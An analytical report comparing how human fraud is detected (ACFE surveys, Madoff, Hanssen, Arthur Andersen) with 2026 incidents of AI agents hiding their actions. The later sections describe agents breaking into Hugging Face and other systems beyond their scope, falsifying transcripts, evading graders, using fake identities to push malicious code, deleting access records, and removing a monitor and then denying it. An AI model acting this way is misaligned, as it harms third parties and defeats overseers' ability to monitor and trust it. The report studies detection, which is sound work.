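Evidence from text conversations shows that AI systems produce persuasive messages far faster than people can. No one has tested whether this greater volume makes each act of concealment harder to detect.

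## How organizations have caught skilled human deceivers

People in the persuasion experiments couldn't open a ledger, call a bank or ask someone in another department. Organizations can do all three, so their experience with dishonest staff is a better test of the claim that existing checks cope with skilled liars. Those checks catch people, but often a year or more after the deception began, and usually because somebody spoke up.

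### What exposes fraud at work

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about employees who cheat their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. External audits exposed 2%, fewer than the 4% discovered by accident, although 83% of the victims had external auditors for their financial statements.

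This reflects less badly on external auditors than it seems to, because they mainly look for errors big enough to mislead investors, and half of these frauds cost less than $104,000. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss of more than $300,000.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended on a mixture of employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than on the more obvious candidates of investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or stood to receive a reward.

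The typical fraud in ACFE's collection lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third ended within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years and had a median loss of about $1.1 million. The purchasing agent's false supplier would count as a billing scheme, a type that made up 21% of the cases and lasted a median of 14 months.

Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Employee tips therefore exposed about 24% of all the frauds, and customer and supplier tips about 14%. An AI system that works alone avoids only the tips that accomplices would have sent. A customer whose payment has vanished or a bookkeeper who notices a strange invoice could still report the fraud. ACFE doesn't report how many tipsters had taken part in the fraud, so its data can't show how much harder AI systems are to catch because they need no accomplices.

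Training may do less to produce tips than ACFE claims. It says that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to send a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee tipsters had such training and 29% did not. But 67% of all the victim organizations trained their employees, so most tipsters would have had training even if it made no difference. Allowing for that, the ratio is:

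(0.71 / 0.67) / (0.29 / 0.33) = 1.2

A firm that trains clerks to spot odd requests from AI agents should probably expect a gain closer to 20% than to 100%.

### Accomplices, authority and expensive cars

If accomplices often talked, big conspiracies should come to light sooner than solo frauds. In ACFE's data they don't.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection |
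|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Adding people to a fraud may have two effects that cancel out. Each extra person is another potential informer, but a group can also get around checks that would stop one person, for instance when the employee who orders the goods colludes with the one who approves payment. The sample may also leave out some conspiracies that ended early because someone talked. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated, and a scheme that ended after three weeks would rarely be the largest. Even so, the table gives little reason to think that an AI system would go undetected for much longer simply because it has no accomplices.

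The fraudster's authority made a much clearer difference to how long a fraud lasted. The median was eight months for ordinary employees, 14 months for managers and 23 months for owners and executives. An executive can overrule people who ask questions. This suggests that the permissions a firm grants an AI agent may matter as much as how well the agent lies.

Many of the people in this collection didn't need to lie well, so the cases are better evidence about careless employers than about skilled deceivers. When ACFE asked for the main weakness that allowed each fraud, examiners named a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases and a lack of management review in another 18%. The main problem in about half of the cases was therefore a missing check. Only 19% mainly involved overriding a control that existed.

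Human fraudsters may also show warning signs in their lives outside work. Examiners reported at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of cases, most often living beyond one's means (39%) or money trouble (29%). An AI agent would show neither of these two signs, but these figures don't show how much such signs help investigators. The examiners were describing people they already knew to be guilty, and ACFE has no matching figure for honest employees, many of whom also have money trouble. Fraudsters who showed warning signs also caused larger median losses than those who showed none ($125,000 against $94,000), the opposite of what one would expect if the signs were getting people caught early.

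### How many frauds nobody finds

ACFE's collection includes only discovered frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001. When the Enron scandal broke that autumn, all of them fell under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who were afraid of missing another fraud like Enron's, and journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) also searched for one. Companies with other auditors faced less scrutiny, so the researchers could compare frauds revealed under normal and intense scrutiny in the same months.

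The researchers counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen the scandal, so it couldn't have deterred those frauds.

If the same share *f* of ordinary companies and former Andersen clients committed fraud, and normal scrutiny caught a share *c* of frauds, the rate of discovered fraud among ordinary companies was *f* × *c*. If the intense scrutiny of former Andersen clients caught every fraud, the rate among them was *f*. Dividing the first rate by the second gives *c*, so *c* can be calculated without knowing *f*.

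One of their measures was restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, leaving out clerical errors. Their totals and ratio imply about 51 restatements among 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 among 2,404 other companies (4.9%):

*c* = 4.9% / 14.4% = 0.34

They repeated the calculation with three other measures of fraud. The estimated share detected was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 0.47 for all securities fraud that led to shareholder lawsuits and 0.52 for cases that led to SEC enforcement. Their best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), pools restatements with auditor-exposed fraud because new auditors were best placed to find both. On that estimate, two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected in normal times, and about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

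The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, they looked no worse than the others. The researchers also compared the two groups again in 2004–2006, after the panic, and found no significant difference in how often misconduct came to light. If Andersen's old clients had been more dishonest, their misconduct should still have come to light more often.

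The second assumption, that intense scrutiny caught every fraud, is almost certainly false, which would make the estimated detection rate too high. If the scrutiny caught only 80% of frauds, the restatement figure would fall from 0.34 to 0.27. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the detection rate.

The estimate is an upper limit only if the extra cases were genuine. A nervous new auditor might demand corrections to accounts that the old one could reasonably have defended, and each such correction would make normal scrutiny look less effective than it is. The researchers acknowledge that they use "fraud" loosely because they could not establish intent. Some figures also rest on few cases. The one for auditor-exposed fraud comes from 21 cases, about seven of them at former Andersen clients, so two or three more or fewer would change it a lot.

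The estimate still shows that detecting human corporate fraud depends heavily on effort. Most of the hidden frauds had fooled auditors, investors and regulators, yet roughly three times as many frauds came out once people looked hard. That is what one would expect if the hidden frauds differed from the discovered ones in degree. But much of the added scrutiny came from new people, so the collapse of Andersen doesn't show whether its own auditors would have found the same frauds by working longer.

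### What discovered cases leave out

ACFE's median of 12 months means that half of the *discovered* frauds lasted no more than a year. If ACFE's kind of fraud were detected only one-third of the time, as corporate fraud is, about one in six such frauds would come to light within a year (1/3 × 1/2). The real share could be higher or lower, because ACFE's cases mostly involve employees who steal from a company, while the corporate cases mostly involve companies that mislead investors. But the median for all frauds, including undiscovered ones, must be longer than 12 months.

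The more skilled the deceiver, the more likely the statistics are to miss them. A forger whose documents passed every audit and who told nobody would not be counted. The 43% figure for tips therefore describes only how unsuccessful deceivers get caught, and the most skilled may be caught in other ways or never caught. ACFE also excluded frauds in which the examiner wasn't reasonably sure who was responsible, which leaves out thieves whose thefts showed up in the accounts but couldn't be traced to them.

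Long frauds tend to cost more, so choosing the largest case probably has the opposite effect and makes the typical discovered fraud look slower to catch than it is.

Some discovered frauds also stay private. Victims did not refer 46% of ACFE's cases to law enforcement, and 35% of those victims gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. A comparison of AI incidents and human frauds in the news would use two small samples, each filtered by what companies chose to admit.

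### Madoff and the call nobody made

Bernard Madoff was among the most skilled deceivers on record. He ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones, and sent clients statements of trades he had never made. The ABA Journal puts the scheme at $65 billion.

*Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, the law firm Cooley's summary of the official review, lists six detailed complaints to the SEC about Bernard Madoff. The SEC also knew of two articles from 2001 that questioned his unusually steady returns. It conducted two investigations and three examinations in response to the complaints. However, it focused on narrower matters, such as whether he needed to register with the SEC, and never examined whether he was running a Ponzi scheme.

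One phone call to the Depository Trust Company, an independent clearing agency, could have shown whether Madoff held the shares he claimed, because they should have appeared in its records. In 2006 he gave SEC staff his account number there. He later recalled thinking, "Monday morning, they'll call DTC and this will be over," but the staff never called.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that SEC staff had gone easy on Madoff because of financial or personal connections. Its expert considered independent verification of the trades the most critical step, but examiners worked largely from Madoff's own records. One examiner observes, in passages reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*, that a man running a Ponzi scheme won't hesitate to falsify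 records.

A companion review, the SEC's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations*, adds that examiners never contacted Madoff's clients, although several were investment funds that had to keep their own records. The examiners left many contradictions in his answers unresolved and didn't understand how he supposedly carried out his trades. David Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General, told the Senate that his staff had gone through the files of nine SEC examinations of Madoff's firms, dating back to 1990 (Kotz, 2009).

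During the 2008 financial crisis, investors asked Madoff for more money than he had. No check had exposed his fraud by that December, when he confessed to his sons, who told the authorities.

This case supports both sides. Outside confirmation would have worked against one of the most successful liars in the history of finance, which is consistent with the reply. But trained examiners who had a specific complaint and the account number still didn't ask for it. An AI system doesn't have to defeat outside confirmation if the people around it are already inclined not to seek it, and a persuasive system could make them even less likely to.

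### Hanssen and the file from Moscow

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. The Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2003.

The FBI vetted its agents, restricted access to secrets and ran a computer system that could record who looked at which files, but it applied these safeguards weakly to Robert Hanssen, an agent who spied for the Soviets. He never took a polygraph test as an FBI agent. He repeatedly searched the FBI's case system for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and nobody noticed. He put some of the money the Soviets paid him into a savings account under his own name. The Inspector General concluded that he had escaped detection for so long because of deep weaknesses in the FBI's internal security, not because he was exceptionally clever.

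The FBI worked out that someone was betraying its sources, but it suspected the wrong person and spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer.

A Russian source finally exposed Hanssen by supplying material from Moscow's file on him, including a plastic bag with his fingerprints and a recording on which colleagues recognised his voice. His exposure depended on Moscow having a file and someone being willing to hand it over, rather than on the FBI's internal checks.

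Hanssen's case is the strongest human example of the accomplice problem. He hid his name from his handlers, but he still needed them, and they kept what he sent. An AI system that hides its actions for its own ends might have no handler, and so nobody else might hold a file on it. On the other hand, the FBI's computers already held records of Hanssen's searches for his own name, and investigators could likewise use an AI agent's logs to expose it without a defector.

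### What separated duties and outside confirmation assume

Under separation of duties, an organization splits a transaction among several people. One orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays. A dishonest buyer then can't steal alone, because the person who pays requires proof of delivery. This assumes that the others can check the facts for themselves and won't join in the theft.

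With humans, the second part often fails. About half of ACFE's cases involved more than one perpetrator, and the accomplices were most often fellow employees. The AI purchasing agent gets past the same arrangement without an accomplice, because everything the clerk knows about the supplier comes from the agent. Human buyers also fool clerks this way, but if copies of one model held all the other posts, there might be no independent view at all.

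Outside confirmation is reliable only if the outsider is real, honest and reached by a route that the deceiver didn't supply. Human fraudsters can corrupt the outsider, and a bribed supplier will confirm a false invoice when an auditor asks. Suppliers were the second most common group of co-conspirators in ACFE's cases, after other employees, and 83% of the frauds by purchasing staff involved corruption such as bribes and kickbacks.

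Of all the checks, calling the supplier depends least on whether the deceiver is human. An AI agent has no salary with which to bribe anyone, though one that awards contracts could offer those instead. It is more likely to tamper with the contact details in the firm's supplier file, which the firm can get around by looking up the supplier's number elsewhere.

### What mandatory leave and tip lines assume

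Mandatory leave works against frauds that need constant attention. In a scheme called lapping, an employee pockets customer A's payment, covers the gap with customer B's, covers B's with C's, and has to keep going to hide the theft. If the firm sends her away for two weeks, the colleague who takes over credits payments to the right accounts, and some customer gets a reminder for a bill he has already paid. This check depends on the fraud coming to light in her absence and on the replacement not being part of it.

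Mandatory leave is easier to impose on an AI agent than on a person. A firm can give the agent's work to a different system for two weeks every month, without notice and without upsetting anyone. But if the replacement is another copy of the agent with the same notes, it may continue the deception. Leave is also a poor check on frauds that need no upkeep. For example, once a false supplier is in the firm's records and a clerk has paid it, the agent has little left to do until someone asks about the goods.

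ACFE compared victims that had various checks with victims that didn't:

| Check | Victims that had it | Median months to detection, with and without | Median loss, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 44% | 8 / 16 | $74,000 / $149,000 |
| Job rotation or mandatory leave | 27% | 8 / 12 | $65,000 / $128,000 |
| Tip line | 73% | 12 / 17 | $100,000 / $150,000 |
| External audit of financial statements | 83% | 12 / 15 | $100,000 / $150,000 |

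These gaps probably overstate the effect of each check by itself, because a firm that insists on leave is likely to be careful in other ways too. In the same data, victims with employee support programmes also had much lower losses ($80,000 against $125,000), though such programmes probably don't expose fraud themselves. The data also leave out part of the checks' benefit, because frauds they deterred never became cases.

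A tip line works only if somebody sees something wrong, realizes that it is wrong and is willing to report it. People may be more willing to report an AI agent than a colleague, because it can't bully them and they wouldn't feel guilty about getting it removed. But a clerk who made improper payments might still keep quiet for fear that her employer will blame her.

Other people can notice more easily than she can that something is wrong. A warehouse worker sees an empty shelf, a department head sees money missing from her budget, and a genuine supplier wonders why the orders stopped. They can all complain without knowing anything about the agent. Even a system whose accomplices don't know they are helping it depends on people like these not comparing what they have seen. Tips from people in such positions may be a large part of the 43%.

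That protection depends on the people who work at the firm. If the firm also gives the warehouse records, budget reports and bookkeeping to AI agents, it removes many of the employees who would have sent those tips, whether or not AI systems lie better than humans. Customers and suppliers, who sent about a third of the tips in ACFE's cases, would remain, but they can complain only about what reaches them, which excludes payments to a made-up supplier.

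## AI agents that hid their actions in 2026, and how they were found

Victims and outsiders, who expose many human frauds, also exposed some of the worst misbehaviour by AI agents in 2026. Most of it had gone unnoticed because nobody was watching for it. An agent told a person a false story in only a few cases.

| Case | Began | Discovered | By whom | Delay | What gave it away | Did the agent tell a person a false story? |
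|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks out of a test | January | August | Anthropic | About 7 months | Staff were collecting transcripts for outside reviewers | No sign of it |
| OpenAI agents turn a German wiki into a message board | Spring | Late August | Two outside researchers | Roughly 3 to 6 months | Over 15,000 public edits | No sign of it |
| OpenAI models enter Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | Known to OpenAI in August | — | 6 to 10 weeks | — | — |
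| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | Break-in by July 13, culprit on July 20 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 2 days, then 9 days | Stolen credentials that matched | Only in labels on malicious code |
| A Mythos 5 agent uses fake identities in a UK government test | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | The testers | 3 days at most | Unusual network traffic | Yes, to a software maintainer |
| A GPT-6.1 Sol agent switches off safety alerts | October 3 | — | OpenAI | — | — | No sign of it |
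| A GPT-6 Astra agent removes its own monitor | October 6 | — | OpenAI | — | — | Yes, to a programmer |

### Acts nobody was watching for

The longest delay in the table involved no known deceit. In January, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a security exercise against a practice machine. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the model accidentally made the machine unreachable. It tried to abandon the task but couldn't, because Anthropic had set up the test incorrectly. It then broke into someone else's computer and carried on until its budget ran out.

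Anthropic had a transcript of all this, meaning a log of what the model read, wrote and did. It used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts, and they found three other break-ins but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The agents seem to have overlooked the transcripts, rather than read them and been fooled. If so, the seven months are evidence of how well Anthropic searched, but little evidence of how well Claude can hide.

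The human moderator of DseWiki, the German wiki for programmers, noticed something was wrong much earlier than the table suggests. Nairametrics, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that the moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June. The agents made backup pages, and one posted a warning telling others where to look if a page vanished. Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, who were searching the internet for unauthorized agent activity, linked the edits to OpenAI in late August.

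Some messages on the wiki discussed how to evade detection and stay in touch after a shutdown. About half the accounts had names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", which would hide the agents poorly unless they hoped to pass for human researchers. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet, so part of the delay before the public found out was due to concealment by people.

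ITPro reports that Reuters later identified ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used in a similar way, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. The Medicare case was more serious because the models reached nonpublic files. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* mentions it only briefly, as a June breach of Australian public health websites.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

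OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first signs appeared in May. On May 12, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw agents using the store to exchange messages and reaching the internet without permission.

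On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' message board again. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. By July 4, the agents had overloaded the package store and knocked it offline. Responders investigated and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI shut down that installation of the store, fixed some weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents set up a new message board on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face on July 11.

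So people at OpenAI detected part of the activity three times before the break-in. The company says the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signs as ones the company "missed and failed to act on". Sources quoted in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI's tests produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. (OpenAI told Reuters, which wrote the article, that it contained inaccuracies but didn't identify them.)

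Like the SEC with Madoff, OpenAI had useful evidence and didn't follow it up. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. Missing controls also allowed many of the human frauds in ACFE's collection, so this failure isn't unique to AI.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on July 13. When it announced the attack three days later, it had worked out that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

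Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the company's own agents. The agents had stored files outside the company, including credentials for Hugging Face, and OpenAI gave these to Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. The companies could find this match by comparing their records, without having to judge whether an agent was telling the truth.

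The length of the delay depends on which events it is measured between. Hugging Face took two days to find and stop the break-in, and OpenAI took nine to learn that its agents had done it. But 68 days passed between the first exchanges on the message board and OpenAI's discovery that they had led to the break-in.

### What the agents hid, and from whom

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied the break-in from inside OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

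OpenAI had accidentally given many of these agents impossible tasks. They worked out how to produce the answers anyway, but believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts.

At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with these records. In 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, they made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents were also trying to get past a check that didn't exist, because OpenAI had never set up a grader to read the transcripts.

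Agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to evade people. The clearest signs were misleading labels. For example, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and disguised it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". ("CI" is software that automatically tests new code.) The change never reached Hugging Face's product.

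The break-in is thus good evidence that agents can hack and cooperate, but weak evidence about how well they deceive people. It shows some ability to forge records, but the same transcripts show how the agents prepared the forgeries, and the agents made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning.

### Acts covered by a false account

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a clearer attempt to deceive a person. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to see what they can do. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), dates the incident to July 25 to 28.

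Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that researched the people who maintain a real open-source software project. The agent created fake identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

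AISI learned of this separately when, on July 28, its general monitoring picked up what Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* describes as "unusual data transfers." It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Investigators then found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 agents and 2 by a GPT-5.6 Sol agent.

Neither check required anyone to recognize the identities as fake. A maintainer can reject bad code from a stranger without knowing whether the stranger exists, and network monitoring works regardless of what an agent claims. This is consistent with the argument that existing checks also work on AI agents, but a single refusal by one maintainer is compatible with almost any success rate.

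The GPT-6 Astra case is closer to that of the purchasing clerk, because the agent lied to the person it was working for. TechCentral.ie reports that on October 6, while copying code from another project, the agent removed its own monitor, then told the programmer it hadn't. The programmer could in principle have checked the code, but TechCentral.ie doesn't say whether anyone did, or how OpenAI found out. The case therefore shows that an agent will sometimes give a false account, but not how hard that account was to detect.

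Three days earlier, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Someone had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it treated the alerts as messages. This hid information from people who would have wanted it, but there is no report that the agent lied about switching the alerts off.

There may be many smaller cases. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary of an earlier METR report, counts about 25 of 44 incidents as deceptive and says five could have fooled users even on closer review. If the summary is accurate, closer review would have exposed most of the deceptive incidents but could have missed about a fifth of them.

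### Where the intent is unclear

According to Yeni Şafak, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. The agents used temporary email addresses and private accounts, and afterwards deleted access records or made them unreadable. Asymmetric Security thought the agents might have been covering their tracks, but it couldn't rule out that the rules of a test had led them to work this way.

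More records could help show whether the agents were hiding their actions or tidying up. If they deleted their records much more often after forbidden downloads than after harmless ones, concealment would be the better explanation. If they did so equally often after both, they were probably tidying up. OpenAI could make this comparison, but a firm that sees only what the agents left on other people's websites may not be able to.

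OpenAI has the same difficulty with its October cases, even though they happened on its own systems. According to TechCentral.ie, the company admits that it can't explain what the agents did and doesn't yet know whether they took their instructions too far or are inclined to avoid being watched.

AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access but did not explicitly tell them what was off limits there, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This ambiguity may explain why an agent thought it could contact strangers, but it is a much weaker explanation for the fake identities or for editing the evidence when challenged.

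Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that people had asked these systems to hack and the systems had done so. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that developers have a strong financial incentive to prevent this behaviour and still can't. Both were talking about why agents misbehave, and even if both are right, it is still unclear how often people fail to notice.

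### What transcripts reveal that human cases don't

Transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in showed that the agents knew they were doing something wrong. One agent noted that the user had authorized it to attack only its assigned target, not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Earlier accounts had left the question open, and in late July Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents might not have thought of it as cheating.

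Investigators rarely get a running account of what a person was thinking, and even the file that exposed Hanssen was not one. Wijk and colleagues could also connect nearly every message on the board to the agent that wrote it. They searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each message in a random sample of 100, and from this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

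The transcripts also show the agents treating one another as accomplices. A search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling people about the misbehaviour, and none did so. A few agents objected to what others were doing, but they posted their objections on the message board or kept them to themselves. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because that would have been manipulation.

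If 700 human accomplices each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance of at least one report would be 99.9% (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰). Nobody knows the true figure for people, and ACFE's data gave little sign that larger groups get caught sooner. Some of the agents saw no easy way to reach a person, which a firm could fix by providing a way to do so. Still, the silence of 700 agents is the best evidence from 2026 that a check that relies on accomplices to talk can fail against AI. Copies of one model may all make the same choice, so adding more copies wouldn't necessarily produce an informer.

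### The limits of reading transcripts

Transcripts were much more useful for explaining the break-in than for detecting it. Network alerts and matching credentials exposed the culprit before anyone read the transcripts in detail. Claude Opus 4.6's transcript was likewise no use as a warning until someone opened it.

The main obstacle for investigators is the volume of text. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis.

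The AI assistants that Wijk and colleagues used ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This creates an obvious risk that the assistants would fail in the same ways as the agents they were examining. When one assistant described the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that the change's label was deceptive. A second assistant, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first had overstated the concern. Wijk and colleagues saw no direct evidence that the assistants lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

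The investigators also couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. So they couldn't run follow-up experiments on that model. Redwood Research counts the ability to run such experiments as an advantage of catching an AI over catching a human spy.

The records also covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, partly because some of the agents' virtual computers had reset and wiped recent history. More importantly, if an agent had falsified its transcript perfectly, a reader would find no sign of it. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, because they would have expected to see some half-successful attempts between the crude tests and a perfect forgery.

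Much of what investigators learned came from reasoning that the agents wrote in plain language. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. If that continues with later models, investigators could still see what an agent did but would often have to guess why, as they do with people.

### Lie-detection probes

Another approach is to look inside the model for signs that it is lying. A linear probe takes the numbers that represent a model's internal activity, multiplies each by a weight learned from known examples, and adds up the results. If the total falls on one side of a threshold, the probe labels the statement a lie. In principle, this could catch an agent whose story is consistent and whose written reasoning looks innocent.

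von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that existing probes are far from reliable. They had three language models answer factual questions both normally and in the role of a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. This gave them 8,916 answers on which to test eight probes. Many of the probes did badly, especially when the true and false answers both appeared under the instructions for the same character.

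The researchers suspected that the probes were detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as obedience. Models are trained to be honest, so a true answer is usually also an obedient one. To separate the two, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". The correct answer breaks the formatting rule and the wrong one follows it, so a probe that actually detects obedience will score the wrong answer higher.

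They built similar tests for answers that a model finds likely and for beliefs that a character holds. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A probe that detects obedience instead of honesty could be poor at catching an agent like the one running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which seems to have thought it was following instructions when it switched off the alerts.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that passed all three tests. That is encouraging, but they also designed the tests, and a model that plays a flat-earther on request isn't hiding anything from the person who asked. In the 2026 cases where the trigger for discovery is known, people found the misbehaviour through network traffic, public edits, stolen credentials or old transcripts, not through probes.

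### Why the short delays prove little

Every known delay in the table is shorter than 12 months, the length of a typical fraud in ACFE's collection. This doesn't show that people catch AI agents faster, because agents this capable are recent. A concealed act that began in January 2026 could have lasted at most nine months by October, and one that lasted as long as Hanssen's deception would not come to light until around 2048.

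A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that agents begin concealed acts at a steady rate over nine months, and that each act has the same chance of discovery in every month it continues. If the true median delay is *m* months and *T* is the length of the period, the share discovered by the end is:

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*), where λ = ln 2 / *m*

The same assumptions give the median delay among the acts that people have discovered so far.

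| True median delay | Share discovered within the nine months | Median delay among those discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 58% | 1.6 months |
| 12 months | 22% | 2.3 months |
| 36 months | 8% | 2.5 months |

The true delay in the last row is 12 times that in the first, but the delays investigators would see differ by less than a month. The larger difference is in the share of acts still hidden, which nobody can work out from a list of discovered cases.

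The real cases also weren't discovered as steadily as those in the model. Several came to light in August, after the Hugging Face break-in prompted OpenAI to review its agents' activity more broadly and while outsiders were searching for more cases. Some of the acts were months old by then. Closer scrutiny found misconduct that ordinary scrutiny had missed, as it did with Arthur Andersen's former clients.

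Five of the cases in the table have a known delay. Counting nine days for Hugging Face, the median delay is 1.4 to 2.4 months, which is the Medicare portal's. The observed median would probably be about the same whether the true median were three months or three years.

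## Studies that could settle the question

Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from the incidents of 2026, because nobody knows how many concealed acts people missed. They could create the concealed acts themselves, in an experiment or inside a working firm, so that they know the total. Or they could study real cases and estimate how many remain hidden, using a register of incidents or two separate searches of the same records.

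### A matched experiment

Researchers could create a year of order, delivery and payment records for an imaginary firm. In some versions, an insider has created a fake supplier and must hide this from reviewers. The insider is either a skilled person, such as a fraud examiner who did well in earlier rounds, or an AI agent with the same access and goal. In other versions, every supplier is real, so the researchers can count false accusations.

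Each reviewer sees cases of both kinds. She gives a verdict from the insider's explanation alone, another after reading paperwork that the insider could have written, and a third after seeing records outside the insider's reach, such as the bank's. Existing comparisons of AI and human deceivers mostly stopped at the explanation and used amateurs. The later stages matter because people judge better with methods such as the strategic use of evidence than from statements alone, as *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) also notes. (A reviewer may be slow to abandon her first verdict, so some reviewers should get the records from the start.)

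The experiment has to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers detect 20% of human cases and 10% of AI cases. The number of cases needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.8416 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates and *p̄* is their average, 0.15. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.8416 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. Filling in the numbers gives:

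*n* = (0.9897 + 0.4208)² / 0.1² ≈ 199

To tell 20% from 15%, researchers would need 906 cases in each group.

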